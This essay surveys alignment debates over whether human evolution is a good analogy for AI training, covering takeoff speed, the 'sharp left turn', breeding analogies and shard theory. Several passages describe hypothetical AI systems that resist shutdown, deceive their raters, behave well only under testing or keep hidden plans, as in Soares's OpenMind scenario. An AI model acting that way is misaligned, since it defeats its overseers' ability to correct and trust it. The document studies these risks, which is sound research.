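Christiano replied that chimpanzees are bad at engineering because evolution wasn't selecting them for it. Evolution had not been selecting for useful creatures and failing to produce them until humans appeared. Humans are also better at the things chimpanzees are selected for, but by a much smaller margin. Groups of humans easily outcompete groups of chimpanzees, but selection acts mostly through advantages to individuals, and he considered the power of human groups almost a side effect. On this view, evolution optimizes for something quite different from "humanity dominates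 the world".

Christiano argues that an optimizing process makes steady progress on the measure it optimizes, while other measures can change very rapidly. AI developers will optimize for usefulness, so he expects usefulness to grow fairly smoothly, and an AI at the chimpanzee stage should already be quite valuable. In 2008 Yudkowsky had said that selection working at a constant rate produced a sudden jump in ability. Christiano could accept this and answer that evolution was not selecting for the ability that jumped.

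This reply greatly weakens the human example, but it holds only if developers are optimizing for the abilities that make an AI powerful. If an important ability arises as a by-product of training on something else, it could appear suddenly even under Christiano's own rule.

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo examined the argument and became only slightly more inclined to expect a very fast takeoff. Commenters discussed whether AI developers would keep finding every simple change that makes a system much more powerful. One thought it obvious that simple changes could make chimpanzees far better at accumulating culture, since humans had evolved somehow. For this commenter, the important question was whether there was any reason to expect human engineers to miss such changes. Another doubted that the answer would reveal much about takeoff speed.

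### Byrnes on who designs the learning algorithm

Christiano left the mapping between evolution and AI development alone and questioned what the human jump proved. Steven Byrnes went after the mapping itself in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. He named the 2019 paper as perhaps the most explicit discussion of the picture he had in mind, and he broke that picture into three parts:

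- People write and run an outer algorithm, such as gradient descent, which searches automatically for an inner algorithm.
- The outer algorithm does most of the real design work. The programmers look at what it found and can't say how the thing learns or why it works.
- The resulting inner algorithm is the AGI all by itself. It can answer a hard question without further help from the outer algorithm, just as a person can answer one without first waiting for evolution to improve the family.

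Byrnes argued that AGI would not be developed in a way that had all three features, though he had no objection to any two of them. Without the second, the outer search only adjusts a handful of settings in a program that people designed and understand. Without the third, the outer algorithm keeps running while the system is in use, which is how he thinks of a person who keeps learning throughout life. He considered both cases plausible.

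Byrnes's case begins with how engineers have copied nature before. People who wanted flapping machines studied wings and aerodynamics and tried things out, rather than breeding generations of body plans. People likewise invented and programmed all the well-known learning algorithms. Byrnes explained this by saying that automated search is best for finding algorithms that are very complicated and need little computation to run. An image classifier fits, because it runs thousands of times a second and has to capture what trucks look like from every angle. A learning algorithm, by contrast, may occupy a supercomputer for weeks, yet it works by fairly simple principles, such as the rule that things seen once will probably turn up again.

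The time each trial takes makes the search even harder. If the inner algorithm has to build its understanding of the world from scratch, as Byrnes thinks a human brain does, a single trial could take weeks or months, perhaps over a year. Programmers would inspect each result, form a hypothesis and change the code rather than wait for thousands of trials. A few dozen trials might yield a few dozen bits of information, enough to tune some settings but not to invent a learning algorithm.

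Byrnes also expected a learned design to run slowly. A neural network mostly multiplies matrices, whatever it is computing. If the inner algorithm needed a sorting routine or a working memory, the search would have to assemble one from matrix multiplications. Programmers who knew what was needed could write it directly, using operations the chip runs efficiently. He thought their version might be orders of magnitude faster.

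He argued that the evolution analogy would be right only if training produced a model that starts with a rich understanding of the world and can extend it indefinitely on its own, by methods the programmers don't understand. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, already had part of this. But he saw a problem with training such a model. Suppose it must read a biology textbook and pass a quiz. It can pass by learning from the book or by already knowing the contents, so the more it knows at the start, the less pressure there is on it to become a good learner. Evolution avoided this problem because the genome is too small to hold much knowledge. The builders would also have to solve the central problem of AGI twice, once in the training algorithm and again in the model.

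Byrnes called this the weakest part of his case-by-case argument and invited objections to it. He thought the evolution analogy would work best in a situation that, by his account, has no precedent in nature. He doesn't count even the human brain as an example, because he thinks people are born with instincts but practically no knowledge.

### The replies to Byrnes

In the sharpest comment, a reader called the post "pretty strawmanish" and accused Byrnes of ignoring *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay in which Rich Sutton argued that general methods using more computation eventually beat built-in human knowledge. The commenter also listed research on automated search for learning algorithms, including AutoML-Zero and Jeff Clune's proposal for AI-generating algorithms. The commenter pointed out that Co-Reyes and colleagues had used an evolutionary search in 2021 that arrived at temporal-difference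 learning, a standard reinforcement learning technique, and suggested that this was exactly what Byrnes had said never happened.

Byrnes replied that the search had chosen only the loss function, which by his calculation held at most 104 bits. People had written everything else, probably many thousands of lines of code. The researchers had also deliberately made their search space broad enough to contain existing algorithms. Byrnes read Sutton's essay as advice against writing facts about the world into a program by hand, and every success it describes uses a learning algorithm that people wrote. Another commenter denied that the post attacked a straw man, arguing that the comparison with evolution was a vague idea that its supporters seldom spelled out.

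This is a good answer about Co-Reyes, but GPT-3 was a harder case for Byrnes. Several commenters observed that it can read an article, or a few worked examples, and then do better on related questions. Gradient descent produced this ability without anyone programming it. One commenter said that if only algorithms humans understand count as learning algorithms, it is hardly surprising that humans designed them all. The same commenter noted that machine learning, unlike aircraft design, already depends on enormous automated searches, so the history of flying machines may be a poor guide. Byrnes partly conceded this, writing "Outside views only go so far", and added a caveat about GPT-3 to the post.

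The commenter also challenged the estimate of lost speed, arguing that builders can choose a network whose operations suit the chip and let training use them. The commenter expected an overhead well below tenfold for almost any algorithm people care about. Byrnes answered with the example of an older type of network that would have to learn to do tree search with components unsuited to it, but neither of them had measurements.

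Rohin Shah, an AI-safety researcher who likes the evolution analogy, suggested that the disagreement depended on whether a reasonably efficient AGI could work without changing its own weights after training. Byrnes thought it couldn't. He wrote that a person can make sense of a banana hat at first sight by combining familiar ideas, but can't learn linear algebra that way, because each new concept depends on earlier ones. Shah thought an AI might keep such knowledge in an external memory, with developers retraining the weights every so often. Another commenter agreed that the weights would have to change, but expected training to discover the rule for changing them. Training would then still resemble evolution, which shaped both the brain's large-scale structure and the way it learns.

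When readers asked Byrnes to put evolution back in his table, he already accepted the parallel between evolution and automated tuning. He added that parallel in 2025, the same year he presented evolution as the designer in a story about human drives.

Shah eventually separated two uses of the analogy. He thought evolution was a good analogy for how inner misalignment can arise, but a poor one for the process by which people will make AGI. Byrnes confirmed that his post was about the process, so it largely doesn't challenge the central example of the 2019 paper. Nor was he offering reassurance about values. He told another commenter that the brain contains two possible inner alignment problems. The first has evolution on the outside and the whole brain on the inside, while the second has the brainstem on the outside, supplying rewards, and the neocortex's learning algorithm on the inside.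 The second worried him more, and he thought it was no easier, "just different". It is close to the problem that shard theory took up in 2022.

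## The 2022 argument for a sharp left turn

In June 2022 two forum posts from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) linked the question of values to the question of sudden ability, as Arbital's story about daemons had done earlier. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* listed reasons why AGI built by anything like current methods would probably kill everyone. MIRI later published an edited version that keeps the passages on evolution almost word for word. Yudkowsky's colleague Soares developed one part of the list in *A central AI alignment problem* and called it the "sharp left turn".

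Yudkowsky and Soares both thought people could solve alignment in principle. Yudkowsky wrote that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He would have accepted even an AI with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. Soares considered alignment a fairly normal scientific problem, but thought almost nobody was working on the hard parts.

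Yudkowsky mainly worried that people have to succeed the first time they run an AI strong enough to kill them. They can't train such an AI by letting it try lethal things and correcting the results. They have to train it in safer conditions and rely on its good behaviour to *generalize*, or carry over to situations outside its training. Its abilities have to generalize too. Yudkowsky wanted an AI that could stop everyone else from building a dangerous one, and his deliberately exaggerated example was destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI runs on. Nobody could learn to do that by failing a thousand times. Both posts therefore compare how far an AI's abilities generalize with how far its alignment does.

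### The Moon landing and condoms

Soares expected that some team would eventually have an AI that could master physics, bioengineering and psychology, and could therefore threaten the whole world more or less by itself. He thought the AI would probably not need explicit training in its most impressive skills, just as humanity reached the Moon without first going through many generations in which the worst rocket engineers died off.

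Soares used condoms to illustrate that humans did not come to value inclusive genetic fitness once they could reason about it. Apes eat because they are hungry and have sex because it feels good. They can't be motivated by genetic fitness because they can't reason about it. When humans became able to, they didn't start choosing meals by calculating their fitness, and they invented condoms so they could enjoy sex without having children. Soares added that people would fight anyone who tried to take away their enjoyment of good food and told them to calculate the fitness benefits by hand.

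In Yudkowsky's cookie example of 2007, the surroundings had changed and the taste bud had stayed the same. In Soares's example, the important change is in the mind. A person who understands genetics perfectly well and uses a condom has no false belief for anyone to correct. Yudkowsky wrote about AI in similar terms in *AGI Ruin*, where he treated becoming much more intelligent as itself a drastic distribution shift, because it opens up new options in the world and new ways of thinking. Soares also noticed that clever people are eager to make their beliefs more accurate, but not to replace their liking for good meals with explicit fitness maximization. (He later defended the underlying claim in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*.)

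To show how this might happen with AI, Soares invented a company called OpenMind. It trains its systems in video games and other simulations and finds that they readily pursue objectives described in English. It trains them to let certain characters remove them from a game, as practice for accepting shutdown, and to avoid strip-mining in Minecraft, as practice for limiting side effects. They answer moral questions as well as they answer any others. The company concludes that alignment was easy, but then one system makes the sharp left turn. OpenMind had trained it not to convince itself that bad situations are unlikely, and that training still works in the new domains. The training to accept shutdown stops working, and the system begins to deceive people when this is useful.

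Unlike the AI in the 2008 debate, the system in this scenario doesn't have to rewrite its own code. Soares accepted that self-improvement might happen, but pointed out that humans had far surpassed other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

### The argument in order

Neither post lays out its reasoning as a formal argument. Put in order, the premises run roughly as follows.

| | Premise | Support in the 2022 posts |
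|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strong enough training produces abilities that work far outside the training situations | Partly evolution (the Moon landing), partly a general claim that good thinking has a simple core |
| 2 | Reality corrects false beliefs and bad reasoning in every domain | A general claim about optimization |
| 3 | Nothing comparable corrects a wrong goal that scored well in training | A general claim, illustrated by condoms |
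| 4 | Abilities therefore generalize further than alignment | Follows from 1 to 3, with humans as the observed case |
| 5 | Strong abilities undermine restrictions such as accepting shutdown | A general claim about planning |
| 6 | The change comes quickly, so many safeguards fail at about the same time | Evolution |

Yudkowsky wrote that reality "hits back" at wrong predictions. Suppose an AI runs a warehouse and overloads a shelf because it believes the shelf can hold 500 kilograms when it can hold only 300. The shelf's collapse is bad for the AI whether it wants to get goods to customers or just wants tidy shelves, so gradient descent will favour a true belief under either goal. Now suppose that tidy shelves and quick deliveries went together in every training warehouse. An AI that wants tidiness will score exactly as well as one that wants customers to get their goods, so training will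 not penalise it for having the wrong goal.

Yudkowsky thought that questions such as what the environment is like have close to a single answer, and that even a simple outer process will push a mind toward it. He thought goals have no such answer, and concluded, "Capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far."

Soares compared good thinking to a well that many kinds of training lead into, because the same lessons about how to think usefully apply in all of them. He described the goal as a free parameter of the well, meaning that a mind in it can still be aiming at anything. He saw no similarly strong pull toward the goals that people want an AI to have.

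Restrictions that the trainers added are also liable to fail when an AI falls into the well. Staying in existence helps with almost any goal, as Yudkowsky had noted in 2001, so an AI that is good at planning will tend to find reasons to avoid shutdown. Yudkowsky compared the problem to training a system on a lot of arithmetic and then getting it to say, as a special case, that 222 plus 222 is 555. The exception might hold on problems like those in training, but it conflicts with everything else the system has learned, and he expected it to fail on new problems.

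### What is left without the human case

In a later exchange about *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Pope took Soares to be claiming that general features of optimization had caused the human leap and would cause another in AI. On this reading, evolution is mentioned only as evidence for those features, so one can remove the human case and see which premises have other support.

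The contrast between beliefs and goals holds up best. It requires only that training scores behaviour, and the 2019 paper had already used its lamp and button example to make the point about goals without any biology. But training also leaves a false belief alone if the belief never matters during training, so an AI trained only on warehouses could be completely wrong about volcanoes. If the AI later has to deal with a volcano, its mistake will spoil nearly any kind of plan, so it has a reason to correct the mistake whatever its goal is. It has no such reason to correct the goal. The argument therefore works best for a system that keeps learning after training, or that has learned general methods for working things out.

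The argument also assumes that people can't correct a wrong goal, although developers do penalize behaviour that reveals one. Yudkowsky answered that human raters make regular, predictable errors, so an AI that learns what they approve of will learn those errors too. He also argued that a capable enough AI can raise its score by deceiving the raters. This is a serious problem for human supervision, and it doesn't depend on the analogy with evolution either.

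The claim that planning undermines restrictions also has support that doesn't depend on human evolution. Yudkowsky reported that MIRI had tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would let people shut it down without trying to get itself shut down, though one small group's failure is limited evidence.

The premise that abilities will generalize far loses much more of its support. Yudkowsky proposed that intelligence has a simple core to explain why humans can walk on the Moon, and this human ability is also his main evidence for the core. Without that evidence, the premise rests on Soares's comparison with the laws of arithmetic and the observation that an AI able to perform the most important tasks would have to generalize. That observation doesn't show that training will produce such an AI.

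Very little is left of the expectation that the change will be fast. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky supported it with a timetable in which farming arrived about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year takeoff. Even then, human behaviour did not immediately diverge from reproductive fitness. Contraception and many other technologies arrived near the end, much too quickly for natural selection to respond, and many of the assumptions that had kept behaviour in line with fitness failed together. This history is worrying for a developer because tests during most of the takeoff would have given reassuring results, but it covers only one species.

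Soares relied on the same history. People told him that some larger body, such as a state, would have a slightly weaker AI before a small team could build an overwhelming one, and could keep any single system from taking over. He replied that in the one real example, continuous natural selection had produced a sharp kink in measures such as airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity. He listed the usual responses, among them that natural selection wasn't optimizing intelligently and that humans had simply invented culture, the explanation Pope took up in 2023. He did not try to refute them, and wrote that he was summarizing his point "instead of arguing for it".

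Yudkowsky expected readers to object that gradient descent differs from evolution, for instance because it has less of an information bottleneck. In a passage that MIRI kept in the edited version, he replied that such readers give great weight to cases where no outer process produced a general intelligence, and little weight to the one case where it did. This is a fair warning against ignoring the human example, but it doesn't answer the objection, because by the 2019 paper's reasoning the bottleneck made a mismatch unusually likely in the human case.

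The number of cases also depends on which analogy one prefers. One reader asked Soares whether raising a child would count as a real example of developing intelligence.

Even without the analogy to evolution, there is still an argument that an AI could become very capable while keeping a goal that only looked right in training. But the 2022 posts' claims about how likely this is, and whether it would happen too fast for anyone to respond, rely heavily on the example of human evolution.

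Soares didn't expect much new evidence to settle the matter in time. He acknowledged that on his model most of the advance warning had already arrived, so people who were sceptical in 2022 would probably stay sceptical until it was too late. He did not count an AI's good answers to moral questions as evidence either way. Chimpanzees follow human cues more easily than squirrels do, he wrote, but this doesn't make an enhanced chimpanzee any more likely to remove its hunger drive once it understands genetic fitness. He said a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so might seeing AI pass certain ability thresholds without a sharp left turn, though he couldn't specify the thresholds in advance.

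### Breeding as the closer comparison

Later the same month, Christiano (2022) offered the best-known alternative to the natural selection analogy in this argument. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* lists 19 points of agreement with Yudkowsky and 27 of disagreement, mostly without giving arguments for the disagreements.

Christiano conceded quite a lot in two of his points of agreement. He accepted that training an AI to maximize a reward doesn't generally give it an inner motive to maximize that reward. He also thought that an AI learns a good model of its environment more reliably than it learns a habit such as "generally being nice", which is close to saying that beliefs hold up better than values.

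He rejected natural selection as a guide to how training will turn out. He called it "a relatively weak analogy for ML training", mainly because people can deliberately shape the training. He thought animal breeding was a better comparison. If someone had actively bred humans to be friendly and corrigible (willing to accept correction and shutdown), he thought they would quite likely have those traits across the whole current range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans kept running the breeding programme carefully, he thought it would plausibly break down only far beyond current human abilities.

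Selective breeding differs from natural selection as an analogy for training because a breeder can choose a trait, set up a situation that would reveal its absence, and keep the animals that do well. Natural selection favored only reproduction, and our ancestors never encountered condoms, which would have revealed what they really wanted. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a later post written against the analogy in Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, emphasizes the breeder's control over the environment and compares it to developers' control over a model's training text.

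Breeders also work in small steps and can look at each generation before producing the next. Christiano saw nothing in foreseeable ways of building AI that would require a drastic leap from low intelligence to high, since developers can keep training a system as it gradually becomes more intelligent. He thought Yudkowsky was applying the analogy with primate evolution poorly and was overconfident about sharp jumps. He considered the questions about what makes AI generalize as it does subtle and mostly unanswered, but thought people could learn a lot about them in advance.

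Christiano's example is a thought experiment, since nobody has bred humans for friendliness. He called the conclusion it suggests "much more tentative" than the one people draw from natural selection, and the example also includes an eventual breakdown. A commenter who agreed with most of the post was "pretty uncertain" about what would happen in the breeding case.

Yudkowsky thanked Christiano in the comments for a "Solid contribution" and discussed other parts of the post. Soares had already granted something similar before Christiano wrote, in a parenthesis near the end of his own post. He acknowledged that humans have a better chance than natural selection did, because they can foresee these difficulties and adjust the training. He said that a fuller case would have to explain why current proposals still didn't look hopeful. He discussed those proposals in his next post to explain why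 he thought the field was neglecting the problem.

Some years later, a MIRI staff member answered the breeding comparison more directly, stressing that this was a personal view. They gave the example of tigers, which are bright orange because their prey can't easily tell orange from green. Selection made tigers hard for their prey to see but didn't make them less visible to anyone else. Even deliberate breeding has side effects, such as the breathing problems of bulldogs and pugs. And while a dog breeder starts with a dog, a neural network could vary in far more ways, many of which its developers don't know how to check.

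Dog breeding shows that deliberate selection doesn't guarantee the intended result. It is a good reason to expect surprises from training, but a weaker reason to expect the particular failure in the human case. A pug's breathing problems are easy to hear, and a breeder who cared could select against them. The dangerous traits are those that no test reveals, including a willingness to behave well only during tests. Yudkowsky had put this kind of deception on his list. Christiano thought that researchers could study it before they had an AI that could fool them about everything else.

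### DeepMind's separate claims

Later in 2022, Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma, Ramana Kumar and Mary Phuong, researchers at the AI company DeepMind, tried to make the scenario precise enough to examine piece by piece. According to the Longterm Wiki's summary, their two-part *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model* separates the generalization of capabilities from the generalization of goals and values. It also suggests finding out which alignment properties hold up when capabilities change and which are fragile, to help people design safer training.

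The scenario then depends on three claims, which *What is the "sharp left turn"?* also uses:

1. Capabilities will generalize to many domains.
2. Alignment techniques that worked before will fail during this transition.
3. People will be unable to prevent the transition or to align the system while it is happening.

This version no longer requires sudden change. Its first claim can be true whether capabilities improve in many domains at the same time, improve in a discrete jump, or spread gradually. The short definition on the AI Alignment Forum's *Sharp Left Turn* page requires only that capabilities generalize across many domains as an AI trains while the alignment properties of earlier stages do not. It mentions neither speed nor human evolution. Speed still matters for the third claim, because people have more time to respond if they see a change coming. Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda argued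 in another post that we may be able to see sharp left turns coming.

The Moon landing supports the claim about capabilities, at least by showing that such generalization is possible. People's use of condoms supports the claim about alignment to the extent that natural selection resembles the techniques developers use, a resemblance Christiano disputed. Human evolution offers almost no evidence about whether people could intervene, because nobody was supervising natural selection and trying to keep our ancestors interested in fitness.

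## Shard theory's case for human learning as the better comparison

Christiano's breeding analogy still concerned whole generations. In the summer of 2022, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed looking at a single lifetime instead. Pope was a computer science PhD student at Oregon State University, and Turner was a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. They thought the way people acquire their values was the best available evidence on how learning produces values, and they called their account of that process *shard theory*.

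Pope and Turner, like Byrnes, assume that the cortex learns mostly from scratch, with innate reward strengthening whatever thoughts seem to have led to it. Suppose a girl is stroking a dog when her reward circuitry fires. The next time she sees a dog, she is a little more likely to think of going over to it. After many such occasions, she has a lasting tendency that affects her decisions when dogs are around or come to mind, though nothing in her genes refers to dogs. Pope and Turner call such a tendency a shard. An adult has many shards, active in different situations, and together they make up her values.

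### Why start from people

Turner complained that alignment researchers tended to invent an idealized agent, as he had himself, and then ask how to make it want something simple, like as many diamonds as possible. But some people already care about diamonds, so a real sequence of causes, starting with genes and an upbringing, must have made them care. Researchers who study that sequence are studying something that certainly exists, while a new design may turn out to be impossible. Turner credited Pope with the habit of asking how humans deal with a given alignment problem.

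Some readers were unconvinced. One compared the idea to saying that atomic nuclei contain a lot of untapped energy, which is true but doesn't explain how to extract it. Another doubted that anybody values diamonds for their chemistry, since most buyers want a symbol of wealth.

A more serious objection was that people may treat one another decently partly because none of them is much stronger than the rest. They treat animals a good deal worse, and someone who had been able to destroy all opposition since childhood might not turn out kind. A defender answered that no bird can lift a ton, yet the principles behind bird flight also work for aircraft that can. Some people do care about animals, and until someone knows how that happens, nobody can say whether the same process would work in a much more powerful mind. That uncertainty is a good reason to do the research, but not to expect a good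 result.

### What the genome can't find

Suppose engineers want an AI to value trees. The network will probably form a concept of a tree during training, but nobody knows beforehand which parameters will hold it. So nobody can write code in advance that rewards the network whenever that concept is active. Turner argued in July 2022 that the genome faces the same difficulty with a brain.

Turner's main example was the fear of death. A child learns what death is, and the concept won't form at a predictable place in her cortex. Genes therefore can't specify a circuit that detects when she is thinking about death and makes her afraid. He drew the same conclusion about thoughts of cheating on a partner, being scammed or meeting someone of higher status. But genes can specify a circuit attached to the nerve cells that carry signals out of the eye, because those cells are in much the same place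 in every baby. That circuit could respond to cute faces by triggering reward. He concluded that genes influence values mostly through such simple circuits and through general settings of the learning process.

If he was right, the genome can't locate the concept of a person, yet most people end up caring about other people. AI developers, who can't locate concepts in an untrained network either, might then get similar results by choosing the right rewards.

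One commenter thought genes might be able to locate a concept. They could encode the equivalent of ten pictures of trees and, once the brain matured, form a connection to whichever neuron responded most strongly to all ten. Turner had considered a simpler possibility, that a concept might form at a predictable position relative to others. He replied that people blind from birth have a very different layout of brain areas and still care about other people.

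He initially put the chance that evolution had found a workaround below 4 per cent. He raised his estimate to about 8 per cent after talking to Richard Ngo, then lowered it to 3 per cent in late August 2022. In October 2024 he raised it to 30 per cent because of *gradient routing*, a technique for steering what a network learns into chosen parts of it. He thought genes might do something similar, which would make the location of what the brain learns roughly predictable. But the case for the lifetime-learning analogy needs only the weaker claim that people learn most of their adult values.

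Behaviour genetics seems to count against even the weaker claim. *The heritability of human values* uses it to criticize shard theory, and a reader of the theory's main essay pointed out that twin studies trace part of the variation in people's biases to genes. Turner answered that mathematical ability is heritable too, though our ancestors were never selected for algebra. Genes could affect how well certain brain regions learn without encoding any mathematics. Similarly, genes that made company slightly more rewarding would probably make sociability run in families. A comment on the critique estimated that describing the innate reward circuitry would take perhaps thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult likes would take millions or billions.

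### Pope's case for setting evolution aside

Pope applied this picture to the evolution analogy in August 2022. He was answering the passage on genetic fitness in *AGI Ruin*.

Pope replied first that selection adjusted the genome, not anyone's values. Once we know how a particular woman learns, what rewards her and where she grew up, he argued, knowing the history of selection doesn't further help us predict what she will value. He thought AI training was much more like her learning than like selection, because gradient descent adjusts the network itself, as experience adjusts a brain, and networks and brains both have far more adjustable parts than a genome.

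There is also much more evidence about lifetime learning than about evolution. The human species evolved once, under selection pressures that researchers can only partly reconstruct. Billions of people have grown up with slightly different brains and surroundings, and psychologists can study them now. Pope gave rough weights to his sources of evidence on how inner values relate to an outer objective, with about 60 per cent for human learning, about 4 per cent for evolution, and the rest for sources such as economics, microbial ecology and machine learning. He later added that learning more about deep learning had shifted his weights a lot toward results from machine learning.

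Billions of people provide less evidence than their number suggests, because they all share nearly the same brain design. They are more like many runs of one training program on different data than tests of many different programs. Pope granted that humans occupy a tiny region of the space of possible minds, but replied that human evolution is an even narrower sample of possible optimization processes.

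Pope also argued that evolution had no real chance of producing people who wanted inclusive genetic fitness (IGF). Selection can favour a trait only if it varies between individuals, and no ancestral human had the concept of IGF, so none could care about it more than another. "Risks from Learned Optimization" had already explained in 2019 why such a goal would be hard to build into a brain. Pope added that selection had no variation to act on. In Turner's terms, reward can't attach a value to something a person never thinks about.

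This considerably weakens Soares's condom example. By the time people understood genetic fitness, they had long been forming other values, and selection had never acted on whether their reward circuitry would make them care about it. But an AI that learns from human writing will probably have a concept of human values while developers are still training it. That removes one obstacle, but the reward still has to strengthen the right concept, and the network will also have a concept of what its raters approve of, which fits nearly all the same rewards.

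Pope thought individual lives suggested a fairly straightforward link between rewards and values. Someone who grew up loving dogs probably doesn't want a future without them. Even with enormous power, she would be very unlikely to wipe them out, though he acknowledged that many people would damage themselves through reckless self-modification. This is a direct response to the fear that greater ability by itself makes values alien.

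Readers asked what objective people were supposed to have met through human learning. A defender suggested "learn the things that causally contributed to IGF in the ancestral environment", such as cooperation, sex and sweet food, and judged people well aligned by that standard. A sceptic replied that this amounted to lowering the standard until people met it. The sceptic added that evolution had made millions or billions of attempts, with little chance that any one failure would cause a global catastrophe.

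The defender thought evolution's targets made sense because food, love and revenge give a learner frequent feedback, while feedback on IGF comes rarely and partly after death. The sceptic then brought up Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who worries about astronomical waste, the loss of enormous numbers of possible future lives. It is hard to see what reward circuit evolved for that concern. The defender answered that the idea of a long future took thousands of years of culture to develop, and that developers could train an AI to imitate the kind of thinking that leads people to care about it.

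Mathematicians are a less exotic case. Nobody has innate circuitry for the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers, but people do have drives to relieve confusion and to win admiration, and these can lead someone into number theory. A mathematician would probably refuse a drug that merely gave her the feeling of having solved the problem, because she wants the proof itself. Shard theory explains this well, since in that theory a value can form around whatever a person was thinking about when the reward came. The example also shows that people's values can be far from anything the reward circuitry detects, so an engineer who knew that circuitry's whole design would have had trouble predicting number theory.

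### Ice cream and the two training runs

In February 2023, Yudkowsky used the ice cream example again on the *Bankless* podcast. The following month, Pope (2023) went through the interview claim by claim in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* and put the chance of doom at around 5 per cent.

Pope explained the example through lifetime learning, in which a child comes to want ice cream because eating it activates her innate reward circuitry. The reward creates her preference, so his lesson for AI was "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions". He added that this isn't easy, because developers often use learned reward functions whose exact shape they don't know.

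Several commenters objected that humans were trained in one environment and failed in another. Pope answered in a long addition to the post. Like Byrnes, he matched the genome to the training code and the brain's learned connections to the network's weights. Evolution works on the genome, so each generation has to learn its values afresh.

In one thought experiment, identical twins are separated at birth. Ida grows up in a town with an ice cream stall, and Ruth grows up on an island where nobody has heard of ice cream. At ten, Ida asks for ice cream every Saturday, while Ruth's favourite food is mango. The twins have the same genes and almost the same reward circuitry, but they had different experiences, and each came to want what had rewarded her. The example compares two copies of the same learner, rather than one child whose behaviour changes when she is trained and then moved to new surroundings.

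Pope said the same of ancestral and modern humans. They are separate training runs on different data, but the evolution analogy treats them as one system that was trained and then deployed. He expected two systems trained on different data to behave more differently from each other than one system does when given both kinds of data, so counting our evolutionary past as training would make AI seem less predictable than it is. He repeated the point in his April 2023 essay, which turned to capabilities.

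The story includes something like deployment only if Ruth visits her sister's town. When she first walks past the stall, she acts on wants she formed on the island, so what she does then is evidence about generalization. If she tries a spoonful, her reward circuitry fires and her training continues.

Yudkowsky, however, was comparing a human lifetime with one run of a finished model. On the podcast he had remarked that, unlike people, who get smarter over their lives, current AI doesn't get smarter as you run it, and he later clarified that he meant GPT-4 in use, after training. The comparison surprised Pope, but a commenter defended much the same view. A language model is trained once, for a very long time, and afterwards reads a prompt, from which it may also learn something. If evolution corresponds to the training and a lifetime to the prompt, Ida and Ruth are one model with two prompts,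 and their different tastes are the sort of thing a developer needs to predict.

Calling a lifetime "training" or "deployment" doesn't settle what happens in new conditions. As another critic later put it, alignment is about generalization, which is a separate matter from how finely the outer process can control the learner. Pope can accept this and still argue that developers choose the training data and decide what to reward, whereas evolution had no control over what Ida ate.

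The best reply is that developers may not keep that control for long. One commenter wrote that an AI agent will eventually leave its curated training data and go on learning in the world. From then on its makers have chosen "the reward mechanism, not the reward", which was evolution's position. Another commenter suggested that developers not let agents learn in the field, and instead record whatever surprised the system, build it into a simulator and retrain in batches. That would help, but Pope pointed out in the same post that keeping learning separate from use is a choice, and that some researchers already build systems that learn continuously. His argument works well for a model whose weights stay fixed after training, but Ruth's first spoonful is a good example of what could go wrong with an agent that keeps learning from its own rewards.

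An AI with fixed weights may also want an option that it never met in training and was never rewarded for choosing. A reader of *My Objections* thought that overlooking this possibility undermined the whole post. Pope's partial answer was to distinguish behaviours that a system acquires because training rewarded them from those it acquires in other ways. He put the love of ice cream in the first group. The danger that worries most people is an AI that behaves well throughout training and badly afterwards, which the ice cream story doesn't illustrate. The commenter who had defended the prompt comparison agreed that getting what you reward isn't inner misalignment, but called it an outer alignment failure and expected it to be common because developers will choose simple rewards over correct ones.

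Yudkowsky first responded that the post was "kinda long". He was also surprised that Pope had chosen an unscripted interview for a lay audience, and asked for an answer to one item from *AGI Ruin*. A commenter took up the item on genetic fitness and denied that evolution was the only known case of inner misalignment. The commenter argued that human values are themselves misaligned with the human reward system, and that this has happened billions of times. If so, the lifetime-learning analogy offers many cases of mismatch. They are less frightening than the evolutionary one because the resulting values usually have a recognizable connection to the rewards.

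### Innate reward as a precedent

Pope and the AI researcher Nora Belrose turned that connection into a positive argument in *AI is easy to control*, published in November 2023. They argued that parents and teachers can influence a child only from outside, yet most people still turn out reasonably pro-social. The innate reward system changes the brain directly, and it reliably gives people empathy for their friends, parental instincts and a wish for revenge when others harm them. Developers have similarly direct access to a network but better tools, since they can read every parameter and gradient descent can adjust all of them.

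Supporters of shard theory cite as a success the same reward circuitry that Yudkowsky used as his standard example of failure. One supporter imagined an anthropologist 100,000 years ago who somehow understood the innate reward system. She could have correctly predicted that people today would care about their children and their own group. A critic replied that good behaviour in training is always very weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. But the anthropologist's prediction also rests on her knowledge of how the reward system works, and developers don't understand some of their learned reward functions that well.

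Pope and Belrose also argued that gradient descent would dismantle an AI's secret murder plot, because the plot would take up circuitry that could be improving the AI's performance. One reader objected that large networks have spare neurons. The neurons that would plan a murder might also help the model predict the plots of murder mysteries, in which case training would tend to preserve them.

Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, applied the argument to people. Someone can have a secret desire for years and think millions of other thoughts without the brain overwriting it, so the argument evidently fails for human brains. In the discussion under the post, Belrose asked why anyone should expect the reward system to overwrite every secret desire, and how Byrnes knew that it didn't overwrite some. These are reasonable questions, but they make the precedent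 less useful. If the reward system leaves such desires alone, its success with empathy is weak evidence that training would remove a hidden plan.

Byrnes described his remarks on human alignment as among the more "nitpicky" parts of his reply. He was pessimistic for two main reasons. He thought competition and failures of coordination could lead to a takeover even if there were an easy technical way to control AI. He also thought nearly the whole essay would stop applying if developers began to train AI very differently from current language models. He had in mind AI that learns the way he thinks brains do. Belrose answered that her argument covered this too, as long as developers directly update the system's internal circuitry.

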